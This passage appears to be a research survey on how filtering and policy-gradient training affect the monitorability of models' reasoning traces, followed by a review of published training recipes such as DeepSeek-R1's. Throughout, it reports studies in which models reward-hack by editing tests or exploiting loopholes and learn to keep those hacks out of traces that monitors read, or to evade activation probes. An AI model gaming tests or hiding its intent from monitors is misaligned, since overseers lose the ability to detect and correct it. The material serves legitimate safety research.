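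A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 came tenth in this ranking, well below R1 itself, whereas Jose's judge rated the distilled models higher. The two methods measure different things. Jose's judge marks a trace down for meaningless passages, while a long trace that spells out every step can help a weak model even if parts of it are odd. Which form of training is better for legibility therefore seems to depend on who has to read the trace.

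Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied style in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 920 traces from DeepSeek-R1, without removing those with wrong answers, and compared it with models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the same base. On AIME 2024, the distilled model scored 61.2% and the best reinforcement learning model scored 50.6%.

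The distilled model's traces were hesitant and changed direction, often using "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", much as R1's do. The models trained with reinforcement learning wrote formal, step-by-step solutions that closely resembled the base model's. Reinforcement learning changed how often they used some mathematical terms but hardly increased their use of words that the base model rarely wrote. Imitation changed the style far more than policy gradient did here because the training traces came from another model. A model that imitates its own filtered traces has no such outside influence, so its style should change more slowly, and any odd wording it already uses often will also be in its training data.

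## What changes when the reasoning itself is judged?

When a monitor judges the reasoning trace during training, a model that hacks can avoid being flagged either by no longer hacking or by no longer writing about its hacks. Filtered imitation and policy gradient each encourage both responses. Hacking usually becomes rarer at first, but long training against an imperfect monitor tends to leave the hacks that the trace doesn't reveal. The outcome seems to depend less on the method than on how long training lasts and whether hacking still earns reward.

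### Dropping a flagged trace or penalising it

Suppose a model hacks in 10% of its attempts and admits it in the trace in 90% of those cases. Every hack passes the tests, while honest attempts pass 40% of the time. A monitor reads the traces and flags every admitted hack and nothing else. An update on fresh samples then makes hacking rarer if hacks receive less reward on average than honest attempts, and makes the model less likely to admit a hack if admitted hacks receive less on average than unadmitted ones.

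| Response to a flagged trace | Average hack minus average honest attempt | Admitted hack minus unadmitted hack |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.6 | 0 |
| Drop it from filtered imitation, or give it a reward of 0 | −0.3 | −1 |
| Give it a reward of −1 | −1.2 | −2 |
| Leave it out of the GRPO group | +0.07 | −0.59 |

Without a monitor, hacking is rewarded and admitting it isn't penalized. Dropping a flagged trace from filtered imitation is equivalent to giving it a reward of 0. Hacks then receive an average reward of 0.1 and honest attempts 0.4, so hacking and admissions both decline. Giving flagged traces a reward of −1 instead pushes four times as hard against hacking and twice as hard against admissions.

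Leaving flagged attempts out of a GRPO group in effect gives them the average reward of the others, which is 0.41 here. This puts the least pressure on admissions, but in this example it lets hacking increase slightly.

Hacking gets more reward as the model admits to it less often. If flagged traces get a reward of 0, hacks get more reward on average than honest attempts once the model admits fewer than 60% of them. If flagged traces get −1, the threshold is 30%. If the model made only these two choices and training took many small steps, hacking would fall to about 1.2% with a reward of 0 before rising again. With a reward of −1, it would fall to about 0.02%, and the model would then try so few hacks that any rise would be very slow.

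In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found a similar trade-off when they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the loophole that lets a model replace run_tests(). Their models wrote no reasoning before answering, so the monitors judged either the response or the model's internal activity. As the monitor's share of the reward increased, fewer runs ended in hacking, but evasion of probes (small classifiers that read internal activity) also increased. With the heaviest graded penalty, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers.

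When the researchers dropped flagged attempts instead, the models no longer shifted their internal activity to avoid the probe, although some still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Dropping flagged attempts brought no benefit when language models were the judges.

The pattern of a monitor's errors matters as well as their number. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because a model can't learn to exploit random mistakes. Real judges have consistent weaknesses. In runs with a judge, 29% of hacks came with a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs, and the judge was slightly worse at catching hacks with such explanations.

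### Hidden intent in OpenAI's experiment

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on judged traces. A reasoning model had to make failing tests pass in a small codebase. It could edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. An attempt counted as cheating if every test passed but some failed once the researchers undid the model's edits to them. GPT-4o monitored the model by reading only its trace.

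In the baseline run, reward depended only on the tests. The model learned to cheat and wrote about it openly. By halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every case. In the other run, an attempt earned reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor did not flag its trace.

The second run enforces its rule by withholding reward (the 0 in the table), not by giving a negative score. Filtered imitation with the same two checks would have kept exactly the attempts that earned reward, so a penalty that filtering lacks can't explain the result. The long series of updates on newly sampled attempts is a more likely cause.

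Throughout training, the model under pressure wrote genuine solutions more often and cheated less often than the baseline. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's detection rate fell almost to zero. In a typical trace, the model considered sensible strategies and which files to read, then changed a test so that it passed trivially. Without the separate check, the researchers could not have told that this model was cheating.

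Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor only to select finished attempts, sampling up to 32 per task until one passed. Early in training, the model under pressure produced more genuine solutions than the baseline model and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among its accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while the baseline's stayed low. Midway through training, however, the baseline often failed to produce an acceptable attempt in 32 tries.

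Filtered imitation would not get the protection that selection gave the baseline model, because it trains on the attempts it selects.

### What repeated filtering does

Suppose that 90% of a model's attempts are honest and 40% of those succeed. Another 9% are hacks stated in the trace, which the filter always drops. The remaining 1% are unstated hacks, which always succeed and which the monitor never flags. From 100 attempts, the filter keeps 36 honest successes and one unstated hack, so unstated hacks make up 1/37 of the training data. If the model reproduces its training data exactly and honest attempts still succeed 40% of the time, its behaviour changes as follows.

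| Rounds completed | Honest attempts | Stated hacks | Unstated hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 0% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 93.5% | 0% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 85.2% | 0% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 48% | 0% | 52% |

Total hacking drops from 10% to 2.7% in the first round and doesn't exceed its original level until the third. A developer who stopped after one or two rounds would have a model that hacks less, but none of its remaining hacks would appear in the trace. A developer who continued would see no flags while the share of attempts that pass the tests rose from 42% after the first round to 71% after the fifth.

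When 40% of honest attempts succeed, each round multiplies the odds of an unstated hack over an honest attempt by 1/0.4, or 2.5. If training raised honest success by ten points a round, from 40% at the first filter to 80% at the fifth, unstated hacks would reach only 14%. If honest success stayed at 40% but unstated hacks started at one attempt in 10,000 instead of one in 100, they would reach about 1%. At that same success rate, they would become rarer every round if another check, such as a reading of the finished code, caught more than 60% of them.

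The calculation also assumes that stated and unstated hacks are separate habits. A real model no longer trained on stated hacks might become less likely to hack in any form, since both kinds use the same knowledge of how to cheat. Some hacks may also be too complicated to carry out without written reasoning. Baker and colleagues point out that the hacks in their study were simple, but they expect models to need less written reasoning as they improve.

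### When the two rewards conflict

In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict when judging a trace will make it less informative. They separate the reward for the output from the reward for the trace, and assume that traces start out informative. The two rewards can then relate in one of three ways:

- They are aligned if writing a high-scoring trace also leads the model to a better output, as when a grader rewards sound steps in a derivation.
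- They are orthogonal if a trace can score well and still describe what the model is doing. A reward for writing in capital letters is an example, because a model can announce a hack in capitals.
- They are in conflict if no high-scoring trace can describe the reasoning that a high-scoring output needs. This happens when hacking earns reward but mentioning it brings a penalty.

The researchers tested this in two environments, using both ordinary reinforcement learning and a version that works through the model's context. In one, the model wrote code with a backdoor, and a monitor looked for reasoning about it. In the other, the model had to track the state of a coin through a series of flips, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. A length penalty conflicted with the coin task because it forced the model to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence.

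Monitorability collapsed under in-conflict rewards and stayed high under orthogonal or aligned ones. In-conflict rewards were also much harder to optimise, since models have a strong tendency to reason openly. This may explain why some earlier experiments found no hidden reasoning even though training gave models an incentive for it. The same classification should apply to filters, which also favour some traces over others, but one or two rounds of filtering may be too few for a model to learn something this difficult.

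Whether two rewards conflict in practice also depends on what the model can already do. In OpenAI's coding tasks, an honest solution satisfied both the tests and the monitor, so the conflict mattered only where hacking was easier than solving the problem. Wong and colleagues found less hacking when they made the problems easier. Without a monitor, all their runs on hard problems ended in hacking, but only 60% of runs on easy ones did. Hacking also began about 70 updates later on the easy problems.

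The framework does not cover traces that become misleading without being judged. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO on three tasks that each contained a loophole. In a mathematics task, for example, any negative number counted as correct. On that task and a task of translating theorems into Lean, monitor accuracy dropped sharply even though the reward depended only on the output. The models wrote what looked like genuine reasoning and then gave an answer that used the loophole.

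Adding a reward for passing the monitor made this worse on all three tasks. On the third, which involved short Python programs, the model hacked less for about the first 400 of 1,500 updates, then went back to hacking without being caught by the monitor. A language model rated almost all the final traces as perfectly legible, with averages of at least 3.9 out of 4. On the Python and mathematics tasks, it also rated the traces as more complete after training against the monitor than after training on the output alone. A trace can therefore become easier to mistake for a full explanation while becoming less useful for detecting hacks.

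### Pressure that reaches the trace indirectly

Training against a monitor that reads only the output may also lead to obfuscated reasoning, according to a result by Drori and colleagues that Wong and colleagues cite. There are two likely reasons. The same parameters produce the trace and the output, so a model that learns to write harmless-looking outputs may start to write harmless-looking traces too. And because the trace influences the output, training favours traces that tend to precede acceptable outputs.

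The second route also works through filters. Suppose a model states its plan in the trace for half of its hacks. Suppose also that these hacks are more blatant, so an output monitor catches 90% of them but only 50% of the others. Of 100 hacks, the filter keeps five with a stated plan and 25 without one. The share of hacks revealed by the trace falls from 50% to 17% in one round, although the monitor never saw a trace.

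What a model learns on one task can carry over to others. In experiments with Qwen3-4B, models trained against a trace monitor also hacked on tasks outside their training, including one about medical questions, while the monitor flagged almost none of the reasoning. The published graphs show the clearest of four runs, so the effect may be less consistent than it looks. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites evidence that supervising outputs alone can also produce obfuscation that spreads to new tasks.

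Developers can filter traces without meaning to. OpenAI used its trace monitor to find bugs in its training environments and fixed the ones it found. Baker and colleagues note that this could slowly favour hacks that the monitor misses, because the bugs they exploit stay unfixed. They had found no evidence of this in practice.

The clearest unplanned test came when OpenAI accidentally gave graders access to the reasoning traces during training. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear reduction in monitorability, though OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research reviewed the analysis and mostly agreed. OpenAI still aims not to grade traces, because it expects that enough grading pressure would make them less monitorable.

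Anthropic has made similar mistakes, which could also affect models trained by imitation. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that if developers use traces from an affected model to start training a new one, the new model may inherit some of the obfuscation. Imitating traces could therefore pass on damage from earlier policy gradient training, even if the developer never judges a trace.

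### Training traces to reveal more

Judging can also reward a trace for being informative. *Learning to Be Monitored* describes three ways to train a model to explain how an added piece of information, such as a suggested answer or an incentive to deceive, affected its decision. Self-distillation is the closest of the three to filtered imitation. A frozen copy of the model writes traces with private guidance in its prompt to explain the role of the added information. A separate language model call then removes unclear or inconsistent traces and makes small repairs to others. The original model trains on the resulting traces without the private guidance in its prompt.

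The GRPO version checks whether the answer matches the behaviour that the added information encourages, and whether the trace names that information as a reason and commits to the behaviour. An attempt earns +4 if it passes both checks, −2 if it passes only one, and 0 if it passes neither. In the third method, on-policy self-distillation, the model writes its own traces and a frozen copy with private guidance scores them token by token.

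Measuring the result is difficult because a model might have behaved the same way without the added information. Suppose it gives the encouraged answer 80% of the time with a hint and 20% without. At least three-quarters of the encouraged answers it gives with the hint are due to the hint. If a monitor flags 60% of all those encouraged answers, it could be catching from 47% to 80% of the ones the hint caused. *Learning to Be Monitored* multiplies the upper and lower limits by the share of attempts without the encouraged behaviour that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged, which gives two scores out of 100. Each cell below shows the upper score, then the lower.

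| Model in training | Monitor | Before | Self-distillation | GRPO | On-policy self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-32B | 69.1 / 63.6 | 75.6 / 70.5 | 71.9 / 70.4 | 73.3 / 69.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Llama3.3-70B | 60.4 / 56.0 | 69.0 / 64.4 | 65.4 / 58.9 | 69.3 / 63.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | GPT-OSS-120B | 75.9 / 69.4 | 83.0 / 78.2 | 83.8 / 83.1 | 82.5 / 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-32B | 69.4 / 64.3 | 73.0 / 70.3 | 70.9 / 65.1 | 69.4 / 66.0 |
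| Qwen3.5-9B | Llama3.3-70B | 59.5 / 55.2 | 62.3 / 59.7 | 65.3 / 61.3 | 64.9 / 59.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-OSS-120B | 73.5 / 68.3 | 75.5 / 72.3 | 74.3 / 68.4 | 74.5 / 70.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | Qwen3-32B | 43.3 / 36.0 | 57.2 / 42.7 | 63.7 / 52.1 | 50.9 / 40.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | Llama3.3-70B | 48.1 / 39.9 | 55.5 / 44.5 | 57.3 / 45.7 | 50.9 / 39.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.8 / 36.6 | 65.3 / 50.6 | 76.3 / 61.6 | 57.2 / 45.8 |

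GRPO beat self-distillation in five of the nine comparisons on each score. Its advantage came mainly from the Mistral model, where its upper score averaged 65.8, compared with 59.3 for self-distillation. On the two Qwen models, self-distillation was slightly ahead, at 73.1 to 71.9. The results show that either method can make traces more informative when the judge rewards disclosure. They don't establish which update rule is better, because the training conditions were not matched and self-distillation had more tuning.

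The GRPO reward has an odd side effect in the tasks about deception and deliberate underperformance. These tasks encourage misbehaviour, so an attempt that misbehaves and explains why earns a higher reward than an honest one. This reverses the incentive of a monitor penalty, because the model is rewarded for admitting misbehaviour but not for avoiding it.

Anwar and colleagues rewarded informative traces without telling the model what a monitor was looking for. Their reward measures how much better an output can be predicted from its own trace than from the other traces written for the same prompt:

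reward = log p(output | own trace) − log (average of p(output | trace) over the group)

Suppose a model makes four attempts and one ends in a hack. If the model announces the hack in its reasoning trace, the hacked output might have a probability of 0.8 after that trace and 0.04 after each of the others. The average is 0.23, so the reward is log(0.8/0.23), or about 1.25. If the trace looks like the others and the output has a probability of 0.2 after all four, the reward is 0. Unlike a monitor penalty, this reward is higher for an open hack than for a hidden one.

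The researchers added this term while still rewarding models for passing the monitor. On the Python task, the model unlearned hacking, and on the mathematics task, hacking never emerged. On the Lean task, the term reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. A model could try to cheat by copying its answer into the trace. When the prompt told GPT-OSS-120B that the grader favoured predictable answers, the share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%, although explicit attempts to game the reward stayed at around 1%.

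*Monitorability Is Trainable* uses a similar reward to repair traces that are already damaged. The method concentrates on the least informative traces and limits how much the output after a given trace can change, so that the model cannot easily give its words private meanings. One test started with a model that had learned to hide its hacks from a monitor.

| Measure on Python problems | Before repair | After repair | Rewarding longer traces instead |
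|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that hack | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Genuine solutions | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Hacks that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Other attempts that it wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%. Most of the improvement came from the model writing different reasoning traces that led to correct code. Less of it came from the model admitting hacks it would have carried out anyway. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks.

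Filtering and policy gradient can also work together. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) puts a filter inside GRPO to remove padding, meaning reasoning written after the model could already give the right answer. To find that point, the researchers interrupted traces after each step and asked the model for an answer. They used the results to train a probe on the original model's internal activity. During GRPO, a frozen copy of that model processed every new trace, and the trainer gave heavily padded traces a reward of zero and left them out of the update.

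Suppose four of eight attempts are correct, but the probe flags two of the correct ones as padded. The flagged attempts get an advantage of 0, the other two correct attempts get +1.73, and the failures get −0.58. An ordinary penalty that withheld the flagged attempts' reward would give them −0.58, the same as a failure. On competition programming, the share of traces that the probe marked as padded fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. A length penalty raised it to 37.4%, so shorter traces were not necessarily less padded.

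The filter's effect on accuracy was mixed. GSM8K accuracy rose from 77.8% to 83.0%, but on the final programming test the filtered model solved four fewer of 131 problems than the GRPO baseline. A separate GPT-4.1 judge, without access to the probe's scores, rated 73% of the filtered model's programming traces as faithful, up from 49%.

The probe could still separate padded traces from others after training, which agrees with Wong and colleagues' finding that dropping attempts gives a model less incentive to evade a probe. But the model could not have evaded this probe by changing its internal activity, because the probe read a frozen copy. A model also loses no reward by leaving out padding, but it does lose reward by giving up a successful hack, so this experiment is a much easier test than one involving hidden intent.

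## How do developers combine the two methods in practice?

Developers rarely release a model trained by only one of these methods. Most published recipes fine-tune a model on selected traces and then apply policy gradient, and many add more imitation afterwards. DeepSeek-R1 is among the best-documented cases, and its developers used rewriting, filtering and a language reward to make its traces readable. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether filtering after policy gradient makes traces more informative or only tidier.

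### Llama 2: filtering, then PPO

Meta's researchers combined the two methods before long reasoning traces were common. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of a chat model trained on human preferences. Up to the fourth version, the researchers used only rejection sampling, fine-tuning the model on the best of K responses to each prompt, as in RAFT. After that, they applied PPO to the fine-tuned model.

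Meta generated samples for filtering with only the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. It fine-tuned the smaller models on the filtered responses, so for them this stage was distillation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used the same filtering method for Llama 3, typically sampling 10 to 30 responses per prompt.

### Policy gradient with no imitation first

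Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, credit DeepSeek-R1 with making fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning the dominant way to train reasoning models. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes R1-Zero, a model trained without the fine-tuning step. DeepSeek's researchers made it by applying GRPO directly to a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. They rewarded correct answers and the use of tags to separate the reasoning from the answer, but did not score the content of the reasoning. They omitted fine-tuning because they suspected that imitating human reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

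Each update used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 updates. Every 16 updates, the researchers refreshed the sampling model and drew new samples, about 650 times in all. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common in the traces.

The traces were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The researchers think the cause may be the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. The reward did not penalize switching.

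### A readable start

To train R1, the researchers returned to the base model and first trained it to imitate readable traces. To produce these traces, they had R1-Zero attempt each of thousands of problems several times. They kept the attempts with correct answers and a readable format, using rules to detect repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The researchers also used DeepSeek-V3, their existing chat model, to translate the reasoning into the language of the question.

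This stage went beyond filtered imitation because rewriting traces can introduce a new style, while a filter can only choose among traces that a model already writes. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". The researchers made this change mainly to improve users' experience, and they warn that users may trust such vivid reasoning more than they should. They also acknowledge that R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential beyond human ways of reasoning.

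### A reward for staying in one language

The next stage was GRPO with an extra reward equal to the share of the trace's words that were in the target language. If the target is English and 900 of 1,000 words are English, the trace receives 0.9 on top of its reward for the answer. A correct answer adds 1, so a correct trace in mixed languages still scores higher than a wrong one written entirely in English.

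Among correct traces, however, GRPO can turn a small difference in language into a large difference in advantage. Suppose all 16 attempts at a question are correct, but one is 10% Chinese. The standard deviation of the rewards is then only 0.024, and GRPO divides by it, so the mixed-language trace gets an advantage of −3.87. With no language reward, a single wrong answer among 16 attempts would get the same advantage.

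The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), compares policy gradient training with and without the language reward, using a 7-billion-parameter model that had already imitated the same readable traces. Without the reward, the model's traces gradually mixed languages more, so imitating readable traces was not enough to keep them in one language during policy gradient training. With the reward, language consistency stayed stable, accuracy on mathematics was about the same, and accuracy on programming was slightly lower.

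Like a reward for capital letters, the language reward scores the trace directly but does not penalise a model for announcing a hack.

### Filtering after policy gradient

The researchers then sampled several attempts per prompt from the GRPO-trained model and kept only the correct ones. They found the output "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", so they also dropped traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. About 600,000 traces remained, to which they added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation. DeepSeek-V3 judged some of the answers against a reference. Its instructions mentioned the reasoning process as well as the conclusion, but the researchers did not say whether they gave it the full trace.

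They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on this set for two or three passes, instead of continuing from the GRPO-trained model.

The last stage was another 1,700 updates of reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and consistent language. For the final 400 updates, the researchers added rewards from models trained to score helpfulness and harmlessness. They limited this phase to 400 updates because longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but the harmlessness model scored the reasoning trace too.

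| Model | Latest stage | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | GRPO from the base model | 77.9% | 75.8% | 50.0% | 46.6% |
| R1 Dev1 | imitation of readable traces | 59.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| R1 Dev2 | GRPO with the language reward | 74.0% | 70.7% | 63.5% | 72.0% |
| R1 Dev3 | imitation of filtered traces | 78.1% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 78.1% |
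| R1 | final reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 83.3% |

The researchers attribute Dev1's low AIME score to the small number of readable traces. Later stages made up the loss on AIME, but R1 never matched R1-Zero on GPQA or on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where R1-Zero scored 88.1% and R1 78.8%. Making the reasoning readable may have reduced accuracy on those two tests, but the comparison can't show whether it did, because R1-Zero also used about two and a half times as many GPU hours (101,000 to R1's 41,000). The late filter did not visibly reduce accuracy on the four tests in the table.

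### Which steps made R1 readable?

The evidence is strongest for the language reward, because the researchers ran the same training without it. They report no such test for the late filter, and their stage-by-stage results do not include a readability score. The first fine-tuning stage combined filtering and rewriting, so their effects cannot be separated.

The researchers saw language mixing again during the final stage, particularly when the prompts were in several languages, even though the late filter had removed mixed traces from the fine-tuning data. The finished R1 may still reason in English about a question in another language.

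The models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 allow a rough comparison, because DeepSeek trained them on the same 800,000 examples as Dev3 but used no reinforcement learning afterwards. Jose's judge found a smaller amount of meaningless text in their traces than in R1's, as we would expect if filtering cleaned up the traces and the later reinforcement learning made them messier again. But the distilled models were smaller and started from different base models, and Roytburg and colleagues ranked R1 higher.

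### Many experts, one student

Other developers soon adapted the R1 recipe. For Qwen3, released in 2025, Alibaba's researchers filtered the starting traces, removing those that contained guesswork or whose reasoning did not match the answer. MiniMax trained its M1 model's traces against a reward model, which it had to keep recalibrating because M1 learned to get higher rewards by writing longer traces.

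By 2026, several developers were training separate expert models and distilling them into one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes experts in domains such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, each trained by fine-tuning and then GRPO. A single student model then learned from more than ten of them by on-policy distillation, which replaced an earlier stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K3, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as other models whose developers distilled several teachers this way.

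In on-policy distillation, the student writes a trace and the teacher computes how probable it would have found each token. A common version gives each token the advantage

A = log(p_teacher / p_student)

Training raises the probability of tokens that the teacher would have been more likely to write than the model was, and lowers the probability of the others. This combines policy gradient's use of samples from the current model with imitation's goal of writing like a teacher. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) favors this method over fine-tuning on the teachers' stored traces, because these do not teach the model how to continue after its own mistakes.

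In on-policy distillation, a teacher scores every token, so a 4,000-token trace gets 4,000 scores instead of the single score a verifier would give it. Suppose that at some point the student would switch to Chinese 5% of the time and the teacher 20% of the time. If the student switches, that token gets an advantage of log(0.20/0.05), or +1.39, whether or not the final answer is right. The student can therefore pick up any odd wording that its teachers acquired under policy gradient.

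DeepSeek's researchers compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each step, because scoring only the sampled token made training noisy. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) instead keeps the sampled token's score and adds an outcome reward:

A = log(p_teacher / p_student) + α · A_outcome

where α sets how much the outcome counts. On mathematics and coding, the resulting student matched or beat the best teacher in most domains.

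### Where filtering fits now

Developers now use filtered imitation mostly to prepare data. For *GLM-5* (2026), the researchers used expert reinforcement learning and rejection sampling to improve the fine-tuning data for coding and agent tasks. They kept some traces that contained errors but excluded the faulty segments from the loss. If an agent runs the wrong command and then corrects itself, the model trains on the correction and still sees the mistake as context. Neither RFT nor GRPO separates mistakes from corrections in this way.

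*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning data that also included successful traces from early reinforcement learning runs. The readable reasoning a model first learns from such data may therefore already contain habits from policy gradient. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), fine-tuning comes after reinforcement learning and uses traces written mainly by two other developers' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. The researchers did not filter out wrong answers for part of that stage, so it was distillation rather than a clean-up of the model's own reasoning.

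The order of the stages also varies. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) puts reinforcement learning last, after fine-tuning for about one pass over each dataset, a limit set partly to preserve entropy. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes four consecutive stages of reinforcement learning, ending with chat and style.

| Model | Order of training after pre-training |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning from the base model again, reinforcement learning |
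| GLM-5 | fine-tuning, three stages of reinforcement learning, on-policy distillation from earlier checkpoints |
| DeepSeek-V4 | fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for each expert, on-policy distillation |
| ZAYA1-8B | fine-tuning, four stages of reinforcement learning |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | fine-tuning, on-policy distillation, reinforcement learning |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on other models' traces |

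Some developers also shape traces for safety. Solar Open 2 learned token by token from twelve specialist teachers, including one for safety and one for abstention. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, have fine-tuned models on traces that reason about rules against scheming. Like a monitor's penalty, such training could also teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its traces.

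### What the recipes leave out

These reports often omit the details that matter most for monitoring. The ZAYA1-8B researchers used 660 billion tokens for fine-tuning but do not report the individual datasets. The GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 reports both describe models that grade responses but do not make clear whether the graders read the traces. DeepSeek does disclose that it used different length penalties for V4's three levels of reasoning effort, and these penalties put direct pressure on the trace. At the highest level, DeepSeek also gives the model a standing instruction to write out its entire deliberation, including rejected hypotheses.

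OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their training recipes, so we cannot assume that they use the same stages in the same order.

### Readable reasoning or a readable surface?

A late filtering stage might make a model's reasoning readable again, or it might only teach the model to write tidy text while it keeps the habits it learned under policy gradient. The result probably depends on whether fine-tuning starts from the base model or the reinforcement-learned one. DeepSeek restarted R1 from the base model, so a habit learned under policy gradient could survive only if it affected the traces that passed the filter. The K2-Horizon researchers fine-tuned the reinforcement-learned model, so old habits could more easily persist beneath the new style.

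Fine-tuning can change how a model works internally as well as its style. Hu, Gu and colleagues describe an analysis in which fine-tuning and distillation created many new attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed to reasoning, while GRPO activated far fewer. The analysis did not test whether the reasoning traces became more faithful.

R1's late filter checked the answer, the language, the length of paragraphs and the presence of code, but none of these checks shows whether a trace explains the answer. Such a filter can raise or lower the share of unfaithful traces, meaning those that don't give the real reason for an answer. Suppose 20 of 100 traces are unfaithful, and 10% of these mix languages, compared with 35% of the faithful ones. A filter that removes mixed-language traces keeps 18 unfaithful traces and 52 faithful ones, so the unfaithful share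 rises from 20% to 26%. If the two rates were swapped, the share would fall to 15%.

Researchers could test the late filter's effect by comparing Dev2 and Dev3, the versions of R1 from just before and just after it. They could plant hints in questions and measure how often a monitor catches each model using them. If Dev3's traces were easier to read but the monitor caught no more hint use, the filter would have improved the traces' style but not how much they reveal about the model's reasoning. DeepSeek also added other kinds of data between the two versions, so a clean test would need a third model trained on the same data as Dev3 but without the readability filter.
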